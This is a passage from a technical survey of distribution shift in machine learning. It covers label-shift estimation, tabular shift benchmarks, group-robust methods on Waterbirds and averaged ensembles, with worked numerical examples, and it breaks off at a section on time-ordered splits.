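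5. Retrain, multiplying each example's loss by the weight of its class.

The fourth step works because a prediction depends on the label only through the input. If each class looks the same in source and target, the classifier makes the same errors on each class in both, so any change in the share of predictions each class receives must come from a change in the class proportions. An inaccurate classifier is good enough, as long as its predictions distinguish the classes to some extent.

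Take a classifier that flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives. The source is balanced, and 20% of the target is positive. On the target, the classifier flags $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 34\%$ of examples. The equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_+ \\ w_- \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 \\ 0.66 \end{pmatrix},$$

with solution $w_+ = 0.4$ and $w_- = 1.6$. Multiplying $w_+$ by the source share of 50% gives 20% positives, as it should. With two classes there is a shortcut, which is to subtract the false positive rate from the flagged share and divide by the difference between the two rates: $(0.34 - 0.2)/(0.9 - 0.2) = 0.2$.

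Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies noise. With 1,000 independent target examples, the flagged share has a standard error of 1.5 points, which becomes 2.1 points for the estimated prevalence. Using a weaker classifier, with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, would mean dividing by 0.2 and magnifying the noise three and a half times as much. Dependence between examples increases the error further. If the 1,000 examples are ten images each from 100 patients, and predictions for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the standard error of the estimated prevalence rises from 2.1 to about 5 points.

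More data would fix that, but not a failure of the label-shift assumption. Suppose the target positives are harder to recognise and the classifier flags only 70% of them. It then flags 30% of all target examples, and the method estimates a prevalence of $(0.30 - 0.2)/0.7$, or about 14%. If instead the false positive rate rises from 20% to 30%, the estimate becomes 31%. The second error is larger because there are four times as many negatives as positives.

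Without target labels, the predicted shares alone can't reveal such a failure, since a flagged share of 30% fits a prevalence of 14% exactly. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source data with the estimated weights and comparing its features with those of the target. A difference larger than sampling error would suggest that the classes themselves look different in the source and the target. This problem couldn't arise in their own experiments, which used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made each target by choosing class proportions and resampling images with replacement, so label shift, a fixed target and independent draws all held by construction.

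### When prevalence drifts

Now suppose the classifier's error rates stay the same, but prevalence rises steadily from 10% to 50% over a 30-day test period. Over the whole month, the classifier flags 41% of examples, and the method correctly recovers the average prevalence of 30%. However, the actual prevalence equals 30% only momentarily, in the middle of the month.

The effect on decisions is easiest to see with a model that outputs the probability $s$ that an example is positive, computed for balanced classes. At prevalence $\pi$, the most accurate rule flags an example when $s > 1 - \pi$. The threshold should therefore fall from 0.9 on the first day to 0.5 on the last, but pooled weights fix it at 0.7. As a result, the reweighted model flags too many examples early in the month and too few late in the month. By the last day the target is balanced, like the source, so ordinary ERM has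 the right threshold, and reweighting, which improved on ERM at the start of the month, now reduces accuracy.

An average over the whole month would hide this. A model with fixed weights gets the same total score whatever order the examples come in. Order matters when the adaptation sample covers only part of the period, as it must in deployment, where future X-rays are not yet available.

Lipton and colleagues point out that when an estimate uses a trailing window of recent data, a longer window reduces noise but makes the estimate more out of date. Suppose the clinic takes 100 independent X-rays a day. Prevalence rises by 1.33 points a day, so an estimate from a window of $L$ days lags by about $0.67L$ points, and its standard error is about $7/\sqrt{L}$ points. The sum of the squared lag and squared standard error is smallest at roughly four days, where the typical error is 4.4 points.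 A 30-day window has a standard error of 1.3 points but lags by 20 points. If the X-rays are clustered by patient, as before, the noise is greater and the best window grows to about a week. Someone who wrongly assumes a fixed target would choose the longest window and report the smallest error bar, which doesn't include the lag.

### RLSbench: class proportions and class appearance shift together

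In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when label shift holds only approximately. In their "relaxed" label shift, class proportions may change arbitrarily while the appearance of each class changes moderately, as between hospitals or between photographs and drawings. They built 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. For each pair, they kept the original target and also resampled it at four levels of severity, drawing new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of proportions). These five settings, each with two random seeds, gave 560 pairs, on which they trained over 30,000 models with 13 adaptation methods.

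By their formula, at the most severe level, one of two equally common classes makes up more than 90% of the target in about six draws out of ten.

Most methods beat the source-only model (ERM) when class proportions changed little or not at all, but most did worse than it at the most severe level of change. On images, only Noisy Student still beat it at that level. The methods that did worse included IW-DANN, IW-CDANN and SENTRY, which were designed to handle changes in class proportions. DANN's poor result on Camelyon17 in WILDS 2.0, where class proportions also differed, fits this pattern.

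Garg and colleagues then added two corrections to the existing methods. During training, they drew equal numbers of examples from each class, using the model's predictions as labels for the target data. After training, they estimated the target's class proportions with a regularised version of black-box shift estimation and multiplied the model's class probabilities by these estimates. Together, the corrections often added 2 to 10 points under large shifts and changed the result by less than half a point when proportions stayed the same. Alone, the second correction could slightly hurt some methods when the shift was small.

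How much of this is due to adaptation, and how much to knowing the class proportions? On CivilComments, averaged over all levels of severity, the results were:

| Training method | No correction | With reweighted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Source only (ERM) | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| DANN | 86.6 | 88.8 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 87.4 | 89.3 |

Pseudo-labelling, which trains on the model's own predictions for target data, gains 0.6 points over plain ERM but only 0.2 when both methods' outputs are reweighted. A study that reweighted only the new method's outputs would report a gain of 2.5 points, but at least on this dataset, nearly all of that gain comes from reweighting, which can be applied to ERM too.

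The choice of when to stop training also matters. Garg and colleagues used held-out source data to decide. Using target labels instead made a difference of about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, which is as large as many of the gains. A method that uses target labels to decide when to stop therefore isn't comparable to one that doesn't.

RLSbench relaxes the label-shift assumption but keeps the fixed-target and independence assumptions. Each target has one set of class proportions, and a random 80/20 split separates the adaptation sample from the test data. On Camelyon17, this split puts patches from the same slides, including overlapping neighbours, in both sets. The benchmark can test whether a method tolerates a different class balance, but not how it behaves while that balance is changing.

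### What shifts in real tabular data

Whether reweighting can work depends on which kinds of shift occur in practice. Results from two 2023 benchmarks of tabular data seem to differ on this.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census, traffic-accident and taxi data. They compared 22 methods in over 86,000 configurations. To find out why accuracy fell, they used a decomposition from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It relies on a shared distribution $S$ of inputs that are common in both source and target, with density $s(x) \propto p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Writing $L_P(x)$ and $L_Q(x)$ for the model's expected loss at input $x$ with source and target labels, the increase in loss is

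$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[L_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[L_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q - L_P]}_{\text{changed labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

The middle term compares the same inputs under two sets of labels, so it isolates changes in $p(y \mid x)$. Among 169 source-target pairs with an accuracy drop of more than eight points, Liu and colleagues attribute at least half of the drop to this term in 87.2% of cases. (Their introduction gives the figure as 80%.) They suspect that tables often lack variables that matter, such as local economic conditions when the task is to predict income. Seven of their settings show the range:

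| Source and target | Accuracy drop (points) | Share from changed $p(y \mid x)$ | $R^2$, source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
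| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly old (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Weights of the form $q(x)/p(x)$ do not change the middle term. They might help in the last two rows but could do very little for the taxi data. The final column shows that a model's accuracy on the source predicts its accuracy on the target well only where the inputs account for most of the drop.

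Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 tasks in health, finance, education and public policy. A well-tuned baseline lost between 1.25 points of accuracy, when predicting income in a different region, and 34.5 points, when predicting pupils' answers in different schools. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they found a strong linear relationship between source and target accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. The drop in accuracy was also correlated with the change in class proportions. Source accuracy and that change together explain 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

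The two teams disagree partly because they calculated correlations differently. Gardner and colleagues pooled all tasks, so some of the correlation arises because easy tasks are easy on both source and target data. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each source-target pair. The change in class proportions takes only one value per task, so the evidence for its role rests on 15 tasks, however many models Gardner and colleagues trained on each.

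A change in class proportions can also change $p(y \mid x)$. In the cough example, an outbreak alone raised the chance of pneumonia given a cough from 0.9% to 32%. The decomposition would attribute at least some of the resulting loss to a change in $p(y \mid x)$, even though this is pure label shift, which black-box shift estimation could correct. Liu and colleagues' 87.2% therefore rules out covariate weights as a general remedy, but we can't infer from it how often label weights would work.

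TableShift doesn't show that either. Gardner and colleagues report that methods for label shift failed to remove the accuracy drop, but their benchmark did not allow methods to use any target data. The methods they tried guard in advance against a range of possible class proportions, which is harder than estimating the actual proportions from a target sample. Running black-box shift estimation on the 15 tasks with an unlabelled target sample would settle the question.

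The size of the drop also depends on the choice of pairs. Both benchmarks include a census income task, and the drop is 1.25 points in one and 10.3 in the other. Liu and colleagues picked targets such as Puerto Rico to cover a wide range of changes in $p(y \mid x)$, and Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a significant drop, so neither collection is a random sample of the shifts practitioners meet.

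### Recent methods and the assumptions they drop

One line of work tries to make do without any target sample. It reweights the source so that its inputs become independent of each other. Suppose that in the training hospital, the sickest patients get their X-rays from a portable scanner. A model may then treat the scanner's image quality as a sign of pneumonia. Once the weights remove the correlation between image quality and real symptoms, a regression has no reason to rely on the scanner. The cost is a small effective sample size, especially when the inputs are strongly correlated. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, reduce that cost by learning $K$ sets of weights from different random starting points and averaging them. The expected squared error of the averaged weights is

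$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{K}\,\text{variance} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{covariance},$$

where the covariance is between the errors of two runs. If those errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten runs remove 36% of the variance and infinitely many would remove 40%. All runs use the same training data, so the correlation may well be high. The bias stays the same however many runs one averages.

Another approach is to collect a few labelled target examples. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, estimate $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ directly and need no assumption about the type of shift. At each training step, their algorithm compares the model's losses on a batch of source examples with its losses on a batch of target examples, adjusts the source examples' weights to make the two sets of losses more alike, and updates the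 model using the new weights. This can handle some changes in $p(y \mid x)$. In one of their experiments, 40% of the training labels are random errors, but the weights can favour the correctly labelled examples that remain. However, the algorithm treats the small target sample as i.i.d. draws from the test distribution. If the sample consists of 50 labelled X-rays from five patients, the weights will adapt the model to those five patients.

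*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with two unlabelled sets whose class proportions are known and different. If one set is 80% positive and the other 30%, taking 0.7 times the first distribution minus 0.2 times the second cancels the negatives and leaves half of the positive distribution. The method does this in both source and target. It depends heavily on the stated proportions. If the first set is really 70% positive, because prevalence has drifted since it was last measured, the supposedly positive distribution contains 14% negatives.

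Random-shift models give up on correcting the whole shift. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, assume that a target population arises from the source in two steps. A systematic step changes some of the inputs, as when a hospital specialises in older patients, and ordinary weights can correct for it. A random step then makes many small regions of the data slightly more or less common, with no preferred direction, and this can change $p(y \mid x)$ too. When there is only random shift, the difference between a source average and a target average of any quantity $g(x,y)$ has variance

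$$\left(\frac{1}{n_s} + \frac{1}{n_t} + \delta^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(g),$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the sample sizes and $\delta^2$ is the strength of the random shift. With 10,000 examples on each side and $\delta^2 = 0.001$, the standard error is about 2.4 times what the i.i.d. formula gives, and even unlimited data would reduce it by only 9%. The term $\delta^2$ plays the same part as the variance between hospitals in the Camelyon17 calculation. Because one value of $\delta^2$ applies to every quantity, Jin and Rothenhäusler can estimate it from the inputs alone, without target labels. That is convenient, but it fails if the labels shift more than the inputs do, which is what Liu and colleagues' results would lead one to expect. On three real datasets from multiple sites, their estimator nevertheless had lower mean squared error than standard weighting.

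Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, apply the same idea when only subgroup averages are available from the target. They move a source-trained model part of the way towards those averages, by an amount that depends on the estimated strength of the shift. Under their model, reweighting the source to match the averages exactly is equivalent, in large samples, to moving all the way. This generally overshoots because some of the difference is noise.

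| Method | Target data used | Assumption dropped | Assumption kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | none | that a target sample is available | $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same |
| Fang and colleagues | small labelled sample | a particular type of shift | support condition; i.i.d. draws from one fixed target |
| Kumagai and colleagues | two small unlabelled sets | a particular type of shift; individual labels | known class proportions; one fixed target |
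| Jin and Rothenhäusler | unlabelled inputs | $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same | i.i.d. draws from the target, once it has arisen |
| Zhang and Rothenhäusler | subgroup averages | $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same; individual target examples | the averages come from an i.i.d. sample |

The assumption in the last row also affects the evidence for the random-shift model. Zhang and Rothenhäusler examined five years of daily sales of 50 items in ten stores. They divided the differences between stores by the standard error for i.i.d. data, and the results followed a bell curve wider than i.i.d. sampling would produce. They interpreted the extra width as random shift. However, sales on neighbouring days tend to be similar, and the design effect from this dependence would widen the curve in the same way even if all stores had the same distribution. Repeating the comparison with standard errors that account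 for the dependence would separate the two explanations.

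## Reweighting known groups on Waterbirds

Importance weights are chosen for one target distribution, so they become inaccurate when its class proportions drift. Other methods avoid estimating the proportions by dividing the training data into groups and aiming for good accuracy on every group, so that it no longer matters how common each group is in the test data. Researchers usually compare these methods on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the background of a photograph is a shortcut for predicting the kind of bird.

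### Four groups of birds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds.

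Bird type and background together define four groups. The training counts below come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025). The accuracies are for an ERM model trained for comparison in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Share | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
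| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 72.6% |

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, which is 72.6% for this model. Its average accuracy is 97.3% when the groups are weighted by their shares of the training set. In the test set, half the birds of each type are on each background, because otherwise the two small groups would have too few images to measure their accuracy.

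### Why the mix of groups doesn't matter

Write $A_g$ for a model's accuracy on group $g$ and $\beta_g$ for that group's share of the test data. The shares are non-negative and sum to 1, so

$$\sum_g \beta_g A_g \;\ge\; \sum_g \beta_g \min_h A_h \;=\; \min_h A_h,$$

and the two sides are equal when $\beta$ puts all its weight on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the model's accuracy on the least favourable mixture.

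The ERM model's accuracy is 97.3% on the training mix, 85.4% when all four groups are equally common, and about 73% when every bird is on the wrong background. It cannot fall below 72.6% on any mixture of these groups.

The bound holds even if the group shares change from one test example to the next. If example $i$ comes from $Q_i = \sum_g \beta_{i,g} P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$, the bound applies to each example separately. High worst-group accuracy therefore protects against this kind of drift without requiring a sample from the target for adaptation. Dependence between examples doesn't weaken the bound on expected accuracy.

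### Three methods for raising worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues' method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. It minimises the loss on the worst group, which by the same argument is the loss on the worst mixture:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $q$ for a set of group weights that sum to 1. Training alternates between the two:

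1. Pick a group $g$ at random, then a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the model by a gradient step on this example, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose all four group weights are 0.25, $\eta$ is 0.1 and one group has a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to 0.29 and the others fall to 0.24. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it.

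The weights alone do little for a large neural network, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss on any group. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO reached 100% training accuracy on every group but only 76.9% test accuracy on the worst group. A strong penalty on large parameters raised worst-group test accuracy to 84.6%. Because the network overfits small groups more, they then added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group test accuracy rose to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%.

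In the same comparison, ERM scored 63.7%, and sampling all four groups equally often raised this to 88.0%. Equal sampling accounts for 24.3 of the 27.7 points that Group DRO gained over ERM. The remaining 3.4 points have a standard error of about 1.7. This estimate assumes that the test images are independent and the two models' errors are unrelated, but images of the same species probably form clusters.

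Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids labelling the background of every training image. Liu and colleagues train an ERM model briefly, list the training images it gets wrong, and train a second model on data in which those images appear many times. They hope the first model relies on the background as a shortcut, so that its mistakes are birds on the wrong background. On Waterbirds, the list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). However, the published rates imply that more than half of the images on the list were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works. Liu and colleagues suspect that these images are on the list because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of JTT's gain seems to come from correcting the class balance.

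Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised an ERM model's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background, the situation for which disagreement-based ensembles are designed, reached 94% on grey. Kirichenko et al. therefore replace only the last layer, training the new one on validation images with equal numbers from each group.

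| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | ERM in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 63.7 |
| JTT | validation | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation, also used for training | 92.9 | 74.9 |

### Simple balancing and the choice of model

The ERM scores in the table differ by 11 points on the same dataset. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky et al., 2021) tuned every method over 50 random combinations of settings and got 85.5% from ERM. Group DRO scored 87.1% and JTT 85.6%, so their gains over ERM shrank to 1.6 and 0.1 points. The best method scored 89.1% by randomly discarding images until every group was the size of the smallest, then running ERM on the remaining 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. On MultiNLI, where models judge whether two sentences contradict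 each other and can use negation words as a shortcut, Group DRO still led the next best method by 8.4 points.

ERM did so well partly because Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose its settings. They also chose settings using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives averages over four datasets.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Gain over ERM, before and after |
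|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 0.6, −3.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 78.4 | 61.2 | 4.9, 3.3 |
| Discarding images | 78.8 | 68.4 | 5.3, 10.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 7.0, 7.7 |

Without group labels for validation, every method loses at least ten points, but the gains over ERM change differently. Group DRO's gain hardly changes, the gain from discarding images doubles, and JTT's gain becomes a loss. ERM depends on these labels as much as Group DRO does, which is clear from the gains but not from Group DRO's scores alone.

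Worst-class accuracy may offer a way to choose settings without group labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that choosing by this measure worked surprisingly well. The Waterbirds validation set may make this easier, since it has the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. If a model improves by 10 points on waterbirds on land, its accuracy on all waterbirds rises by 5 points in this validation set, but would rise by only half a point in one split off at random from the training data. Yang and colleagues also found that existing algorithms help with some kinds of subgroup shift but not others.

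### When the content of a group changes

The mixture bound requires that the test groups be the same as the training groups and that each $P_g$ stay the same. Jo and colleagues tested the second requirement by changing only the smallest group in each of three datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In coloured MNIST, the shortcut is the digit's colour, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the best possible score is about 75%.

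| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Smallest group in the test | Group DRO, usual data | Group DRO, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | upright digits | digits rotated by 90° | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | ducks and other waterfowl | seabirds | 94.1 | 91.7 |
| CelebA | blond men without glasses | blond men with glasses | 89.3 | 59.8 |

On CelebA, a version of last-layer retraining that uses only training data fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. The usual test set has only 180 blond men, most without glasses, so the figures after the change probably come from few images. The drops are still too large to dismiss as noise.

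The original Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. With the original labels, Group DRO scored 90.6% on the usual data, and the change to seabirds appeared to improve its accuracy. Correcting the labels raised the score on the usual data by 3.5 points, about as much as Group DRO's advantage over equal sampling.

Jo and colleagues propose a method that also trains on small perturbations of the network's internal features, with larger perturbations for smaller groups. It scored 72.1% on the changed CelebA data, much better than Group DRO but still 18 points below its own score on the usual data. They did not run ERM on the changed data, so we don't know how much of Group DRO's gain over ERM remained. ERM scored 47.7% on the usual data, and glasses may well lower its score too.

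### When the group labels are wrong

Small groups are very sensitive to labelling errors. If 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds are wrong at random, about 53 waterbirds on water join the group of waterbirds on land. That group keeps 53 of its own 56 images, so half of it doesn't belong there. Errors in the bird labels would be worse. At the same 5% rate, about 175 landbirds on land would join the group and make up three quarters of it. Wrong labels keep the loss on these images high, so Group DRO gives them more weight. JTT would probably put them on its list of mistakes too.

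Group labels can also be merely imprecise. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, compared with ERM's 37.8%. Group DRO therefore kept most of its gain over ERM, but lipstick is a good proxy for gender, and researchers would have no such proxy for a shortcut they didn't suspect.

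Recent experiments with wrong labels mostly concern newer methods. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) compresses a dataset into a few synthetic images while trying to treat demographic groups equally. With 50% group-label noise, its measure of unfairness rose only from 13 to 18 points on coloured digits, but from 16 to 38 on a dataset of faces. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) corrupts class labels only in the minority groups. At 60% noise, its method still had 78.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

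*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Group DRO needs group labels for every training and validation image, and that these labels often don't exist in practice.

### A second shortcut

Suppose Waterbirds had a second shortcut, a watermark that appears on 90% of waterbird photographs and 10% of landbird photographs, whatever the background. A model that uses only the watermark would be 90% accurate in each of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be close to Group DRO's best result, although it has learned nothing about birds. Its accuracy would be zero on photographs where the watermark is misleading. No mixture of the four groups contains only such photographs, so the bound doesn't cover them.

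Balancing the groups by background could even encourage a model to rely on the watermark, because it makes the background useless for prediction and leaves the watermark as informative as before. Li and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this effect puzzling and says that no theory explains when it happens. *MiMu* (2025) hypothesizes that adding a weak shortcut can instead make a model rely less on a strong one.

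The usual evaluation would miss the problem because, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, it mainly confirms whether a model avoids specific known shortcuts, not whether it uses meaningful features. Someone would have to notice the watermark before they could test the model on photographs with it removed or swapped.

Once the watermark is known, one could define eight groups instead of four. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that last-layer retraining scales badly to several shortcuts because the groups become too small. The group sizes here support this objection, since only about six of the 56 waterbirds on land would lack the watermark. With a third shortcut of the same strength, there would be sixteen groups, and the smallest would probably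 have one image or none.

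## Averaged ensembles on random and time-ordered splits

An averaged ensemble combines several models trained on the same source data by averaging their predictions. It does not require someone to name groups, as group methods do, or information about the target, as most importance weights do. Researchers call it a deep ensemble if the models are copies of one neural network that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples.

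An averaged ensemble never uses a target sample, so drift and clusters in the target can't distort what it learns, but they can still distort its evaluation. For example, a gain measured on a random sample of past examples may not hold for next month's examples.

### Why averaging reduces error

Take a model that predicts a number $y$ for a given input. Retraining it with different random choices gives slightly different predictions, which scatter around a mean. The squared distance between this mean and $y$ is bias², the size of the scatter is the variance, and the covariance measures how much two runs deviate in the same direction. For an average of $M$ models, the expected squared error has the same form as for Yu and colleagues' averaged sample weights: $\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \bigl(1 - \frac{1}{M}\bigr)\,\text{covariance}$. A single model has an expected error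 of bias² + variance, so the gain from averaging is $(1 - 1/M)(\text{variance} - \text{covariance})$. With invented numbers and five models:

| Case | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | Error of one model | Error of the average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.024 (40%) |
| More bias | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.024 (17%) |
| More similar members | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.004 (7%) |

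With extra bias, averaging still reduces the error by 0.024, but this is a smaller share of the total error. When the members are more similar, the gain nearly disappears, which is why some ensemble methods train their members to make different predictions. Five members already achieve 80% of the gain that infinitely many would, so adding more has limited value.

An averaged ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average squared error by the variance of their predictions, whatever the true label is. Suppose two models give a patient a 60% and an 80% chance of pneumonia, so the ensemble predicts 70%. If the patient has pneumonia, the models' squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, and the ensemble's is 0.09. If the patient doesn't, the models' errors are 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.50, and the ensemble's is 0.49. The ensemble's error is 0.01 lower either way,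 which is a tenth of the models' average error in the first case and a fiftieth in the second.

An unlabelled target sample is therefore enough to measure this gain, but not a gain in accuracy. With a threshold of 50%, both models and the ensemble flag the patient, so averaging doesn't change the decision.

### Which shifts averaging helps with

Averaging predictions requires running every member on every input. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, average the networks' parameters instead, which leaves one network to run. This approximates averaging predictions as long as the parameters are similar, so they start every training run from the same pretrained network and vary the settings only mildly.

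They also work out how each kind of shift affects the error. Write $h_P(x)$ and $h_Q(x)$ for the correct answers in the source and the target, $q(x)$ for the density of target inputs, and $\bar f(x)$ for the mean prediction over training runs. If the labels contain no noise and the models fit the source well on average, the bias on the target is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{bias}^2] \approx \int_{\text{shared inputs}} (h_Q - h_P)^2\, q(x)\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{new inputs}} (h_Q - \bar f)^2\, q(x)\,dx.$$

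The first integral measures concept shift. If physicians adopt a looser criterion in January, five models trained on August data all apply the old one, and so does their average. Covariate shift mainly raises the variance, because the training data constrain predictions less on unfamiliar inputs. Ramé and colleagues prove this for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions. Covariate shift can also raise the bias through the second integral, which covers inputs that never occur in the source.

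Their main experiments use DomainBed, a benchmark that holds out one domain at a time, such as clip art or photographs. The best of 20 ERM runs, chosen on validation data, averaged 64.6% accuracy over the benchmark's five real-world datasets. Averaging the predictions of all 20 runs gave 67.1%, and averaging their parameters gave 66.8%. According to earlier work they cite, covariate shift dominates in these datasets. Averaging failed on coloured MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses in the test data.

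These results fit the theory, although the evidence on concept shift comes from one artificial dataset. Concept shift does not cancel the gain from averaging. If only the labels change, the members' predictions and their spread stay the same, so averaging removes as much squared error as before, but it can't remove the error that the shift adds. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) describes shifts over time in tabular data as mostly concept shift, so the gains there should persist but be small compared with the total error.

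### A larger single model as the baseline

An ensemble of four networks uses about four times as much computation as one of its members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether a single larger network would be just as robust.

They used 137 existing models for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on shifted data. For single models, the two accuracies fall close to a straight line. A method is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted data than this line predicts. Ensembles of four networks fell on the same line as single models, with fitted coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Mixing different architectures in one ensemble didn't improve effective robustness either.

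In a closer comparison, one larger network and an averaged ensemble of four small networks had nearly the same Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the true class. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. They also improved over one small network on largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

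So the ensemble's gain over a small network carries over to shifted data, but a larger network's gain carries over equally well. To show that averaging itself provides robustness, a study would need to compare the ensemble with a single model that has the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Abe and colleagues limit their conclusion to neural networks and note that training a single model to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. They also tested shifts to new image collections and artificial corruptions, not changes over time.

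### TabReD: the same data split in two ways

For data with timestamps, the split can serve as a stress test. A random split draws test examples from the whole period, whereas a time-ordered split trains on data from before a cutoff date and tests on later data. With a random split of restaurant orders, for example, the training set may contain an order placed at the same restaurant ten minutes before a test order. A time-ordered split removes most of these closely related pairs and also exposes the model to drift.

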